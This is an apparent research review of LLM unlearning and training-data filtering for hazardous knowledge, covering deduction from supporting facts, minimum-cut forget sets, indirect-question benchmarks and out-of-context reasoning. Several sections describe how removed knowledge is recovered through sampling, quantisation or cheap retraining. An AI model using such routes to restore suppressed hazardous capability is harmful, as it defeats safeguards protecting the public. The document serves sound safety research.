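The researchers wanted to test this on real facts, but the knowledge bases they looked at had too many gaps. In one, a country's entry listed a neighbour whose own entry didn't list that country. They therefore invented 100 people across four generations, with 400 family relationships, 300 biographical facts such as jobs and birthplaces, and 48 rules about families. They taught all of this to four models with 1.3 to 8 billion weights, then tried to remove 55 family facts, one at a time.

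They score each attempt by its recall and its accuracy. Recall is the share of a minimal set that the method removed, using whichever minimal set gives the best result:

$$\text{recall} = \max_{U^*} \frac{|U \cap U^*|}{|U^*|}$$

Accuracy is the share of facts outside that set that the model retains. If a method removes the sibling fact and one fact about Arthur but neither fact about Molly, its recall is 2/3.

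None of the four unlearning methods reached 0.8 on both recall and accuracy with any model. Gradient ascent on Llama2-7B came closest. At settings that gave a recall of at least 0.8, its accuracy averaged 0.77, so the model lost roughly 160 of the 700 facts it had learned in order to forget one family fact. Most of the damage was to facts closely related to the target. With gradient ascent on the two larger models, accuracy stayed above 0.8 for biographical facts but fell to about 0.6 for family relationships. Removing only the target and leaving its supporting facts in place did very little damage to the model's other knowledge.

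The 0.8 threshold for recall is also lenient, because any recall below 1 means that someone who knows the rules can still deduce the target. If the target no longer follows from the remaining facts, the removed facts must include a complete minimal set, which makes recall exactly 1. The models learned these facts in brief extra training, and Deeb and Roger found that facts learned this way can be easier to remove than facts from the original training. Real knowledge could therefore be harder to remove than these results suggest.

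### When the supporting facts are only probable

Family rules are nearly certain, but most real inferences are not. If someone signs a company's major decisions and attends its board meetings, that person may be its chief executive. A model may also be unsure of the supporting facts. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* takes both kinds of uncertainty into account. Its researchers ask the model whether each possible supporting fact is true, with the options yes, no and unknown, and measure the model's uncertainty by the entropy of its answer:

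$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability the model gives to option $i$, adjusted to match its actual accuracy. $H$ is 0 if one option has probability 1, and 1 if two options each have probability 1/2. A fact counts as retained if the model answers yes and $H$ is at most 1.

The researchers start from the subject of the target fact, follow retained facts for up to three steps, and collect the paths that lead to the object. They give these facts to a stronger language model, which rates from 0 to 5 how confidently one could infer the target from them. They measure the effectiveness of unlearning as the average proportional fall in this rating, so a fall from 5 to 2 counts as 0.6. On 50 test cases, the ratings agreed closely with those of three doctoral students. Where they disagreed, the students had sometimes missed paths in collections of 50 to 100 facts, and the stronger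 model had sometimes missed inferences that took several steps.

The researchers selected 200 facts for each of two models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, from YAGO3-10, a collection of more than a million facts, largely from Wikipedia. They tried five unlearning methods in several versions. In most cases effectiveness fell by at least 20 percent once they took supporting facts into account, and in more than half by over 30 percent.

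Those percentages exaggerate some of the differences, because many methods hardly removed the target at all. One reported fall of 83 percent is from 0.006 to 0.001. It is more useful to compare the methods that did remove the target. On Llama, one version of NPO scored 0.69 on the target alone and 0.585 with supporting facts, while 94 percent of the model's answers about neighbouring facts stayed the same. Another method, SCRUB, scored 0.96 and 0.66, but only 15 percent of the answers about neighbouring facts stayed the same.

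For example, one unlearned model no longer reliably connected the firm B+H Architects with Brookfield Place, a building in Toronto. But it still retained the claims that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The judging model inferred from these claims that the firm had designed the building. This is a reasonable guess but not a deduction, since a property company can own buildings by many architects. The rating measures how well the evidence supports a statement already given to the judging model. Someone who doesn't know the answer has the harder task of picking it out from other plausible ones.

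Unlearning looked more effective when the researchers counted only facts that the model held with high confidence, because this left out less certain facts that the judge could still use. A developer who removes only what the model knows well may therefore leave enough for a good guess.

### Letting the model make the deduction

In these two studies, someone outside the model combines the facts. Other researchers have asked whether the model will combine them itself. *Breaking Chains* (2024) found that when unlearning methods target a fact in the middle of a chain, they struggle to remove an answer that depends on that chain. It proposes letting the model decline such questions when it seems uncertain, but this leaves the knowledge in the weights. The paper also leaves open how far along a chain a developer should remove facts, since all knowledge may eventually connect.

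Dahal, Balasubramaniam and Xiong (2026), in *GONE*, built a test from Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia's fact boxes. They trained models to forget facts using only direct questions, then tested them on direct questions, reversed questions (which start from the other end of the fact) and questions that take two or three steps. Scores range from 0, when an answer contains all the wording of the right one, to 1, when it contains none. After NPO, Llama-3-8B scored 0.635 on direct questions, 0.406 on questions with several steps and 0.209 on reversed questions. The original model scored about 0.1 on all three, so reversing the question brought back most of what NPO had suppressed.

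The paper's own method, NEDS, scored 1.000 on both direct and multi-step questions, and its score for unrelated knowledge fell only from 0.728 to 0.698. This shows that a method can stop a model from answering indirect questions without training on them. But NEDS works by preserving the model's answers about closely related facts. If those include the supporting facts, a user can ask for each one separately and combine them to deduce the removed fact. A method can therefore score perfectly on indirect questions and still fail completely at deep unlearning.

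The benchmark that Qian and colleagues published in August 2026 covers more kinds of indirect question. They tested six unlearning methods on three models, using 500 questions in each of six logical forms about facts from Wikidata, and a smaller set about the Harry Potter books. These are the six forms:

- Chain: on which continent is the country of which Louis Joseph was a citizen?
- Backwards: if every student of Dumbledore's learns advanced magic and someone doesn't, what follows about that person?
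- Elimination: the Minister is either Fudge or Scrimgeour, and it isn't Scrimgeour, so who is it?
- Alias: the question uses another name for the same person or thing.
- Rule: what does Harry Potter have to do as a Seeker, given what all Seekers do?
- Shared feature: what do Hedwig and Pigwidgeon have in common? (Both are owls.)

The table gives each method's forget quality, the percentage fall in correct answers, for Llama-3.1-8B on the Wikidata questions. The task vector method trains a copy of the model to memorise the forget set, then moves the original model's weights in the opposite direction to the change that training produced. PALU makes the model less certain of its most likely words at the start of a sensitive answer. Attention shifting reduces the model's attention to important words in the forget set.

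| Forget quality (%) | Direct | Chain | Backwards | Elimination | Alias | Rule | Shared feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 72 | 83 | 89 | 33 | 69 | 77 | 75 |
| NPO | 72 | 61 | 27 | 31 | 60 | 63 | 44 |
| Task vector | 59 | 64 | 28 | 35 | 40 | 53 | 69 |
| PALU | 21 | 11 | 15 | 79 | 76 | −26 | 81 |
| RMU | 22 | 33 | 11 | 81 | 82 | 7 | 88 |
| Attention shifting | 6 | −16 | −44 | 71 | 62 | −55 | 73 |

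The form of question that was hardest to suppress varied by method. Gradient ascent failed on elimination questions, while PALU and RMU handled those well but did badly on questions that required reasoning backwards or applying a rule. Earlier benchmarks mostly used direct questions and chains, and on those alone NPO looks much more thorough than it is.

Some of the variation may have little to do with memory. The question about Dumbledore's students contains everything needed to answer it, so a model never trained on the books could still infer that the person isn't one of his students. Testing a model that never learned the facts would show how many of the questions can be answered without them. Without that comparison, a low forget quality on backwards questions is weak evidence that the model kept the facts.

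Qian and colleagues also tried three ways of recovering forgotten answers: sampling several answers, emphasising key words in the question, and quantisation, which stores the weights less precisely. They tested each on three models and six unlearning methods. In 40 of the 54 combinations, a larger share of forgotten answers was recovered for indirect questions than for direct ones. For example, after gradient ascent on Llama, sampling recovered 56 percent of forgotten indirect answers and 42 percent of direct ones. Qian and colleagues conclude that unlearning suppresses direct retrieval and leaves the underlying relations largely intact. Guessing could explain part of the gap, though, since a question about continents has very few possible answers and sampling gives the model several tries.

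No single method removed facts well, made them hard to recover and left the model's reasoning intact. On Llama, PALU kept only 49.9 percent of the original model's score on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Qian and colleagues report an overall forget quality of 93 percent for PALU, which is hard to reconcile with their own breakdown by question form, where no figure exceeds 81 percent. RMU kept 99.2 percent of the reasoning score but removed only 22 percent of the correct direct answers, and up to 76 percent of what it suppressed could be recovered.

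The loss of reasoning also makes the forgetting scores harder to interpret, because a model that reasons badly will fail indirect questions whether or not it has forgotten anything. If PALU's high score comes partly from damaged reasoning, a user who can reason from the supporting facts would still get the answer.

### Finding the cheapest cut

To stop users from deducing a removed fact (the target fact), the developer also has to remove some of the facts that support it. *Making LLMs Truly Forget*, from September 2026, proposes a method called DUMIC for choosing which ones. DUMIC treats people, places and things as points and the facts that connect them as lines. A supporting path is a series of lines from the subject of the target fact to its object. The deduction requires every fact on the path, so removing one fact breaks the path, and the path is only as strong as the fact with the lowest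 model confidence.

DUMIC first searches for paths by prompting the model for facts about the subject, then about each thing named in the answers, repeating this for a limited number of steps. It also searches the model's internal signals for names that seem to be associated with the subject but didn't appear in the answers. Another language model then checks whether the facts on each path support the target, since two people can be connected without being related. DUMIC weights each fact by the model's confidence in it and finds the set of facts with the smallest total weight whose removal breaks every path. Finding this set, called a minimum cut, is a standard problem with fast solutions.

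The Weasley family can illustrate the calculation. Suppose the developer has removed the fact that Ron and Ginny are siblings, and the model holds these facts with the following invented weights:

| Supporting fact | Weight |
|---|---|
| Arthur is Ron's father | 0.9 |
| Arthur is Ginny's father | 0.6 |
| Molly is Ron's mother | 0.7 |
| Molly is Ginny's mother | 0.8 |
| Arthur and Molly are married | 0.9 |

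One path connects Ron to Ginny through Arthur, and another connects them through Molly. Removing Arthur's link to Ginny and Molly's link to Ron breaks just these two paths with the lowest total weight, 0.6 + 0.7 = 1.3. But a longer path remains through the marriage. Ron's father is Arthur, Arthur is married to Molly, and Molly is Ginny's mother, which still implies that Ron and Ginny are probably siblings.

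The minimum cut that breaks every path removes the facts identifying Ginny's two parents, with a total weight of 0.6 + 0.8 = 1.4. Removing the same facts for Ron would have a weight of 1.6, any cut that includes the marriage at least 2.2, and removing all five facts 3.9. The minimum cut keeps the marriage and everything about Ron's parents, but the model can no longer identify Ginny's parents.

Complementary suppression involves the same kind of choice. A statistical agency hides the least valuable set of harmless table cells that stops readers from calculating a sensitive one. In both cases, removing the least valuable item that blocks each calculation, one calculation at a time, can leave another calculation possible.

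### How well the cut works

The researchers extracted 4,122 relations among 1,862 people, places and things from the seven Harry Potter novels. For each of two models, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma4-31B, they chose as targets the 100 known facts with the most supporting paths, then compared three forget sets. The first held only the targets, the second held the targets plus every supporting fact the search had found, and the third held the targets plus only the facts in the minimum cut.

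Effectiveness here is how much, on average, unlearning breaks or weakens the supporting paths, where 1 means it broke all of them. The other columns give the share of answers that stayed the same for nearby facts not involved in the inference.

| Model and forget set | Facts to forget | Effectiveness, gradient ascent | Nearby answers unchanged | Effectiveness, NPO with retain term | Nearby answers unchanged |
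|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, targets only | 100 | 0.799 | 0.885 | 0.555 | 0.948 |
| Qwen, all supporting facts | 616 | 0.963 | 0.707 | 0.947 | 0.613 |
| Qwen, minimum cut | 236 | 0.926 | 0.745 | 0.883 | 0.891 |
| Gemma, targets only | 100 | 0.552 | 0.888 | 0.387 | 0.926 |
| Gemma, all supporting facts | 639 | 1.000 | 0.000 | 0.999 | 0.196 |
| Gemma, minimum cut | 232 | 0.690 | 0.905 | 0.583 | 0.844 |

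Removing every supporting fact badly damaged Gemma. With NPO, only about a fifth of its answers about nearby facts stayed the same, and with gradient ascent none did. Gradient ascent also reduced Gemma's score on a set of reasoning tasks from 0.814 to zero. The method's perfect effectiveness score means little, because the measure counts a path as broken if the model answers any question about it wrongly, and a model this damaged would get those questions wrong anyway. Gemma's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell only from 0.760 to 0.738, so a developer who checked only MMLU would have missed the damage.

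The minimum cut avoided this. With NPO on Qwen, it raised effectiveness from 0.555 to 0.883 and changed only a few more of the nearby answers. That was its best result, and some of the gain came from training on more examples, since expanding the targets-only forget set to 236 examples raised its effectiveness to 0.716. With the other four unlearning methods, the minimum cut improved on a targets-only set of equal size by only 0.03 to 0.07. In all five cases, it also changed more of the nearby answers.

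Unlearning only the target facts also broke many of the supporting paths in Qwen. Unlearning evidently affects related facts too, much as it did with the invented families in Wu and colleagues' work. This makes deduction harder, but the developer can't control which related facts are lost.

The method also became less effective as the number of targets grew. On Qwen, average effectiveness was 0.99 with 50 targets, 0.92 with 100 and 0.73 with 200. For one unlearning method, it fell from nearly 1 to 0.49. The researchers suggest that their search may have found a smaller share of the supporting paths for the extra targets. If so, a better search could help, but a developer would have to remove far more than 200 facts to make a model safe in a field such as biology.

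### Nobody has the full list of facts

A statistical agency that withholds cells from a table knows every figure it has published, so it can check whether readers could calculate the missing ones from the rest. Readers can still sometimes work them out using outside information. A developer can't list all the facts in a model, so a removal that blocks every known way to deduce a hazardous fact may miss ways the developer doesn't know about.

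The Harry Potter experiment shows how much a search can miss, because the researchers had also mapped the relations in the novels separately. The search produced 2,618 verified paths on Qwen, compared with 3,197 in the separate map, and 1,376 on Gemma, compared with 2,794. The cut was also much less effective on Gemma, as one would expect if many paths had stayed open. Adding the names found in the model's internal signals raised the share of targets with at least one known path from 76 to 93 percent on Gemma and from 91 to 96 percent on Qwen. The map covers only what the researchers extracted from seven novels, and the models may have learned other relevant facts elsewhere.

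Unlike blanking a cell, unlearning one fact can also damage others that the developer meant to keep. Even if the developer chooses the right facts to remove, most unlearning methods can't reliably remove those facts and no others.

### From family trees to hazardous science

All of these tests of deduction use invented people, novels or encyclopedia facts, so applying their results to hazardous science requires an inference. Hazardous science may be harder to protect from deduction because its conclusions can depend on general principles, whereas a family relationship depends on a few specific facts. Those principles appear in standard textbooks and support many harmless conclusions, so removing them would destroy far more useful knowledge than removing the facts about Ginny's parents. On the other hand, deducing one missing fact might not help much with a dangerous project if carrying it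 out also takes long calculations or practical skill. None of these experiments tests either possibility.

Researchers have measured how unlearning a hazardous subject affects related knowledge, though without testing what someone could deduce from that knowledge. For *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) took the topics of the WMDP biology questions and ranked the 1,000 Wikipedia articles closest in subject to each topic, based on the articles' text. A language model then wrote about 353,000 multiple-choice questions from those articles. The team used these questions to test versions of Llama-3-8B that other researchers had unlearned with eight methods.

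All eight methods lowered scores most for subjects close to the target, and nearly all did less damage further away. The pattern depended mainly on the method. The researchers also tested two of the methods on other models, and each produced almost the same pattern every time. Some methods did lasting damage even to distant subjects, although earlier tests of the same models on MMLU had found only small losses.

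The closest neighbours still survived much better than the WMDP questions themselves. Rinberg and colleagues take this as a sign that unlearning suppresses particular wordings more than the ideas behind them. If they are right, much of the material for a deduction stays in the model. But the comparison is flawed, because the right answer to the new questions is option C 44 percent of the time and B another 38 percent. A model that had lost all its knowledge but tended to choose C would score far above the 25 percent expected from random guessing, so less of the neighbouring knowledge may have survived than the scores suggest.

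*The Erasure Illusion* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different test. It used NPO and RMU to unlearn material from a fantasy novel, a set of toxic comments and a dataset on biological weapons, then applied seven common measures of forgetting. These measures could show success on the targeted text but no notable forgetting of closely related text.

Knowing one fact about a microbe may not help anyone infer another, while a fact from a distant field may supply the missing step. So although these results show that current methods leave much of the related knowledge in place, they don't show how much of the removed knowledge someone could rebuild from it. Rinberg and colleagues point out that if a model can reconstruct a dangerous capability from harmless pieces, a clean removal would have to take out those pieces too.

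## Does leaving the text out of training work better?

Most unlearning leaves facts in the weights, so further training can bring them back. Data filtering should not have this weakness, because a model that was never trained on text about a subject has no hidden facts to recover. Anyone who wants to add that knowledge has to find the missing text and train the model on it.

Filtering can still fail if the missing text is easy to find and quick to learn, or if the model can infer the missing facts from the text that remains.

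### How a filter works

A modern training set has hundreds of millions of documents, far too many for experts to read. For *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues sorted theirs in two stages. A language model first listed key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set, and a simple program then searched the training set for them. About 92 percent of the documents passed this search and needed no further check. The rest could go to a classifier, a small model trained on about 198,000 labelled examples to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology and other text. Running the classifier took less than 1 percent as much computation as training the language model.

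Any such filter misses some hazardous documents and discards some harmless ones. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) reports that this classifier catches 98 percent of the hazardous documents, but that only 44 percent of the documents it flags are hazardous. If a training set contained 1,000 hazardous documents, the classifier would flag 980 of them, along with about 1,250 harmless ones, and miss the other 20.

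O'Brien and colleagues preferred removing too much to removing too little. Their stronger filter skipped the classifier and removed every document the keyword search flagged. That was 8.42 percent of the documents in the main phase of training and 9.36 percent in a shorter final phase that used more specialised text. A weaker filter used the classifier in the final phase and removed only 4.96 percent of the documents there.

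### Ten thousand steps

O'Brien and colleagues trained several 6.9-billion-weight models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered versions of the same data. The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension. On the WMDP biology questions, they scored at chance when they had to rate each answer without seeing the others. For comparison, the team applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model. This worked slightly better than filtering on the multiple-choice version of the questions and slightly worse on the version that hid the other answers.

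The two methods differed much more after further training. Training on ordinary Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking but did not raise the filtered models' biology scores at all. We would expect this if circuit breaking hides knowledge and filtering keeps the model from learning it.

O'Brien and colleagues then trained the models on WMDP's biology forget set, the kind of text that the filter had removed. The filtered models resisted this training for 10,000 steps and 305 million tokens (a token is a word or piece of a word), while earlier safeguards had generally failed within a few hundred steps. This training could supply the answers, unlike Deeb and Roger's test with independent facts, so it measures how slowly a model learns the subject, not whether it has retained knowledge of it.

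Manipulating the filtered models' internal signals gave a less clear result. It raised their multiple-choice scores a good deal, but not their scores when they could not see the answer options. The researchers suspect this taught the models to guess well. Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model made it more resistant to the manipulation and to prompts containing worked examples.

O'Brien and colleagues don't consider 10,000 steps a large number, because someone who can run a hundred probably has the equipment and skill to run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good training text to be harder to get, since even the fairly harmless WMDP materials were expensive to make, and a collection of truly hazardous text would take more expertise. They don't know how closely the effort put into such a collection is related to how well it works.

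The models were also weak by the standards of the time. The team stopped training once the unfiltered model got about half of the WMDP biology questions right, so there was limited hazardous knowledge for filtering to keep out. And filtering seems to suit some purposes better than others. Other researchers who filtered out toxic writing found that their models were sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering works for precise knowledge that appears in a small share of documents, but not for general tendencies such as rudeness, which don't require specific knowledge.

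### Filtering words instead of documents

OpenAI trained GPT-2, an early language model, on English documents, but some contained short French phrases, and the model learned basic French from them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, take this as a warning about filters that keep or discard whole documents. Such a filter can leave a few hazardous sentences in the documents it keeps and remove a great deal of harmless text with the ones it discards.

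Rathi and Radford tried filtering out individual tokens. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to preserve the neighbouring subject of biology. A classifier read each document in both directions and marked the medical tokens, ideally including every word of a phrase such as "insert the catheter" and not just the last. They then compared two ways of handling the marked tokens. With masking, the model still reads these tokens as context, but training never rewards it for predicting them. Removal also replaces each marked token with a blank placeholder, so the model never sees the original.

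They measured the effect as a slowdown in training:

$$\text{slowdown} = \frac{\text{computation used to train the filtered model}}{\text{computation an unfiltered model needs for the same medical loss}}$$

The largest models had 1.8 billion weights. At that size, the model trained with token removal predicted medical text about as well as an ordinary model trained with less than 1/7,000 of the computation. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30.

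The model's predictions change less than that number might suggest, because loss falls slowly as computation increases. If each tenfold increase in computation cut the loss by 10 percent, for example, a 7,000-fold slowdown would mean a loss about 50 percent higher, and a 30-fold slowdown a loss about 17 percent higher. But the largest token-filtered models also scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions. Their scores fell slightly in biology and did not change noticeably in other subjects.

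Both kinds of filtering had more effect on larger models. Larger models learn more medicine when their training text is unfiltered, but filtering leaves them little medical text to learn from, so the gap widens with size. Rathi and Radford warn that this trend could reverse, because a much more capable model might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. Their largest model was far too small to test that.

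Filtering became much less effective when the researchers randomly reversed a small share of the classifier's labels. Removing more tokens than seemed necessary partly made up for a poor classifier, but also made the model worse at everything else.

The developer could still control how the model responded to medical questions after filtering. When trained to refuse these questions, the token-filtered models refused them about twice as often as the unfiltered model did, and still answered ordinary requests. But the document-filtered model refused ordinary requests nearly as often as medical ones.

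### Putting a subject where it can be deleted

If labels are unreliable, a developer can let the model read everything but control where it stores what it learns. Shilov and colleagues reserve a small share of the weights in every layer for the unwanted subject. Training on a document labelled hazardous changes only these reserved weights. When the model trains on a document labelled safe, the developer switches them off, so the rest of the model learns to work without them. Documents with no clear label can change any weight. At the end of training, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero.

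Reserving weights for a subject can compensate for missing labels, because once those weights have specialised, unlabelled documents about the subject mainly change them too. Shilov and colleagues showed this with children's stories in English and Spanish, treating Spanish as the language to remove. When the labels missed even a few of the Spanish stories, a model trained on filtered data learned much more Spanish. With reserved weights, the model's Spanish improved more slowly as the share of missed stories grew, though its English was slightly worse than with filtering.

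They also trained a model with 254 million weights on the English Wikipedia and removed biology. They compared their reserved-weights method with a weak filter, which left out only the biology articles, and a strict one, which also left out medicine, chemistry and the environment. They then retrained each model on biology until it predicted biology text as well as an unfiltered model. This took 85 million tokens with the weak filter, 92 million with either the strict filter or their method, and only 13 million for a model unlearned with RMU. Their method slowed training on everything else by about 6 percent.

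A related design gives each subject its own removable module. In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) trained one model with modules for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and a rare programming language. The developer can leave all of them out for the general public and switch on the virology module for approved virologists. Filtering the training data would require a separate training run for each combination of subjects. For the five combinations in this experiment, the modular model needed a fifth as much training.

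Roland and colleagues score a model's knowledge of a subject as a fraction of the unfiltered model's training. A score of 0.85 means the model predicts text on that subject as well as the unfiltered one did 85 percent of the way through its training. Even a perfectly filtered model scores above zero, because knowing ordinary English helps it predict any text. With complete labels, removing a module worked about as well as filtering in models with 50 million to 5 billion weights. With half of the labels missing, removing a module took out considerably more knowledge than filtering did. The modular model scored 0.60 on the removed subjects, while the filtered models scored 0.85.

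The comparison has some gaps. To test whether the removed knowledge would return, the team retrained the models on only about half a million tokens, and they expect a better-equipped attacker to recover more. They trained just one model of each kind at the two largest sizes. They also don't know whether the separation would last through later training to turn the model into a chatbot. Before a developer releases the weights publicly, it has to permanently delete the hazardous modules, because anyone who has a module can switch it back on.

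### The price of putting the knowledge back

The strongest evidence against relying on filtering comes from models of proteins rather than models that write prose. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which scientists can write as a string of letters. Protein language models learn to predict hidden letters in these strings, much as chatbots learn to predict words. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (October 2026), Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues reported training models of five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion weights, with and without virus proteins in the training data.

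As in the work on language, filtering was selective and had more effect on larger models. Filtered models predicted non-viral proteins about as well as unfiltered ones but did worse on viral proteins, and this gap grew with model size. The team also had the models rank mutations by their effect and measured how well the rankings correlated with laboratory measurements, where 1 is perfect agreement. From the smallest model size to the largest, the correlation for viral proteins rose by 0.196 in unfiltered models but only 0.071 in filtered ones. For other proteins, it rose by about 0.23 in both.

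Retraining on the excluded proteins then restored nearly all of the lost performance at every size. Larger models cost more to restore, but even at 3 billion weights the most expensive recovery took $47 to $79 of computing time. That figure excludes the work of finding suitable data, which is small here because most of the relevant protein sequences are public. The tests measure how well the models make predictions about viral proteins, not how much they could help someone cause harm. The team trained only one model for each combination of size and filter, so small differences between sizes are uncertain.

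Maiwald and colleagues made a similar estimate for *Deep Ignorance* and concluded that someone could reverse its filtering for less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues had reported about 17 hours on two processors for their retraining experiments. Maiwald and colleagues take this as the total for four runs, which makes one run cost about $50. If each run took 17 hours, each would cost about $170 at the same hourly price. Maiwald and colleagues also assume that the model has recovered by the end of the 10,000 steps, but O'Brien and colleagues describe their models as still resistant then, so a full recovery might cost more. Computing time is still a minor obstacle in either case.

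The estimate assumes that someone already has a suitable set of training documents. Maiwald and colleagues say that some people may lack these documents or the skill to retrain a language model. Filtering therefore protects much more when the missing text is rare or hard to assemble than when anyone can download it. For protein models, they suggest controlling access to the models or to the data needed to retrain them.

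*DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, November 2026) found that document filtering can be even easier to undo. The study also used medicine as a stand-in, and removed the most heavily medical documents, which made up a fifth of the training text. It tested whether adding active suppression helps, by taking a step of gradient ascent on some of the removed documents at regular intervals during training. Glarou and Jaggi then measured how much text from PubMed, a database of medical research, each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

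| Millions of tokens of medical text needed | 113 million weights | 521 million weights | 1.03 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |
| Token filtering | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.23 |
| Document filtering with suppression during training | 0.39 | 1.58 | 2.09 |

Suppression during training made the largest model 20 times as hard to retrain as document filtering alone did, with little damage to its general ability. But 2.09 million tokens of retraining is only about 0.01% of the amount used in that model's original training. When the researchers continued retraining well past this point, the suppressed model still did worse than the document-filtered one on tests of medical knowledge, but no worse than the token-filtered one.

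These results are hard to square with *Deep Ignorance*, where filtered models held out for 305 million tokens. The studies define recovery very differently:

| Study | Subject left out | Test of recovery | Training needed after document filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | Hazardous biology | Answering WMDP questions | Still resistant at 305 million tokens |
| Shilov and colleagues | Biology | Predicting biology text | 85 to 92 million tokens |
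| Glarou and Jaggi | Medicine | Predicting medical research text | About 0.1 million tokens |

The choice of test probably explains much of the gap. Glarou and Jaggi's unfiltered model had trained on educational web pages, but the test used research articles. A filtered model could therefore catch up partly by learning how such articles are written, without learning much medicine. Training a model to answer difficult questions correctly would take more text, though nobody has measured how much more on the same models.

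Rathi and Radford's results also suggest that document filtering has a smaller advantage over unlearning than *Deep Ignorance* implies. Their largest document-filtered model needed only about 1.5 times as much retraining as one unlearned with RMU. Masking tokens raised the ratio to 3, and removing them raised it to 13. Rathi and Radford also found that larger filtered models needed less retraining as a share of their original training, but Maiwald and colleagues found that larger protein models needed more.

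### Can a model infer what it never read?

Retraining puts the missing text back. A model might also infer the missing facts from the remaining documents, because a filter removes documents that state a fact but may leave many that bear on it. There is little sign of this so far in protein models. When Maiwald and colleagues left some virus families out of training, the models did worse mainly on those families and did not make up the loss from what they had learned about others.

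Training on permitted data helped a little. Maiwald and colleagues retrained the largest filtered model on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins only, and its score for predicting mutations in viral proteins rose enough to close 63 percent of its original gap to the unfiltered model. But most of that gain was a general improvement unrelated to the missing viruses. The unfiltered model also improved with the same extra training, so the gap between them shrank only from about 0.12 to 0.09.

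Language models have more varied clues to work with. Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning (OOCR) in LLMs*, uses the term out-of-context reasoning for cases where a model reaches a conclusion that requires real reasoning, but that reasoning appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an early example. Researchers trained a model on descriptions of an invented chatbot called Pangolin, including that it speaks German. When they prompted the model as Pangolin, it replied in German, although it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so.

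In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could piece together knowledge censored from its training data. They renamed Paris "City 50337" and trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on statements of the city's distance and direction from other cities. Identifying the city requires combining a few of these statements. One put it 16,900 kilometres from Sydney, which places it somewhere on a large circle around Sydney. The distance from a second city gives another circle, which normally crosses the first at two points, and a third distance shows which point is right.

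The researchers did the same with São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos. They used only reference cities at least 2,000 kilometres away, added small errors to the distances, and gave the model about 5,000 statements for each hidden city. They never trained it to say which city was which. Without writing out any reasoning, the model named the right city 56 percent of the time on average and did better than a baseline on questions about the city's country and typical food.

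Other tests had more mixed results. After training on pairs of numbers, such as 19 and 6, the model could often state the rule behind them (divide by three and round down). It could do this for most simple rules but struggled with more complicated ones. When the examples came from two unnamed rules at once, the model did poorly, though better than guessing. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks given to both. Treutlein and colleagues concluded that the models of 2024 were unlikely to make such inferences in cases that matter for safety, because those cases would take much more complex reasoning.

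Recognising Paris is also different from rebuilding a missing fact. GPT-3.5 had already learned where Paris is and what people eat there, so it only had to connect the new name to that city. A filtered model may have nothing to match the clues to. The tests with numbers come closer to real reconstruction, especially a version with rules such as "add 883", which probably didn't appear often in GPT-3.5's training data. The model did well on those, but the rules are still very simple.

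Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models are Limited in Out-of-Context Knowledge Reasoning*, found that models made almost no inferences from facts learned in training. If a model learns that Joe Biden was born in 1942 and that Stephen Hawking was born in the same year as Biden, it should be able to say when Hawking was born. The researchers taught several open-weight models facts of this kind about invented people, with birth years from 1991 to 2010. Their main model, with 13 billion weights, then gave the right year 5 percent of the time, the same rate as guessing at random among the 20 years. Placing the two facts side by side in the training text raised this only to 6 percent, although the model got every answer right when both facts were in the prompt. Training it on examples of the same reasoning did not help much.

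Differences in training may explain why one team found inference and the other did not. A model that works out where City 50337 is will predict thousands of distances more accurately, so training rewards the inference. With the birth years, the model can memorize each statement, and combining them doesn't improve its predictions. Hazardous knowledge left implicit in ordinary text could resemble either case, because a general principle might help a model predict many scattered documents, while a specific detail might help with only one or two.

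In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) found a similar limit when models had to chain two facts. Models that had learned two invented facts from separate documents could combine them if they wrote out the intermediate step, but not if they had to answer immediately. They could sometimes answer immediately when one of the facts was real and they already knew it.

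Newer models do better with real facts. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* reports that recent models can chain two or three facts without writing out intermediate steps, and that they do better when the prompt repeats the question several times. The models it discusses include Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. Evans gives the example of asking who won the Nobel Prize in Literature in the year Taylor Swift was born. He calls recent posts by the researcher Ryan Greenblatt on such reasoning a notable update on earlier work.

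*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) found that models also use facts from earlier training to explain examples they are given later. So the failures of 2024 are a poor guide to what the much stronger models of late 2026 can infer. However, the newer results mostly concern chaining facts that a model has already learned, which is easier than discovering a fact that nobody stated.

A model's failure to infer something without writing out its reasoning offers limited protection, because most current models can write it out at length. Balesni and colleagues found that this was enough for models to combine two facts they had learned separately. If a filter removes a conclusion but leaves the facts that support it, a model that doesn't combine them during training may still do so when someone asks.

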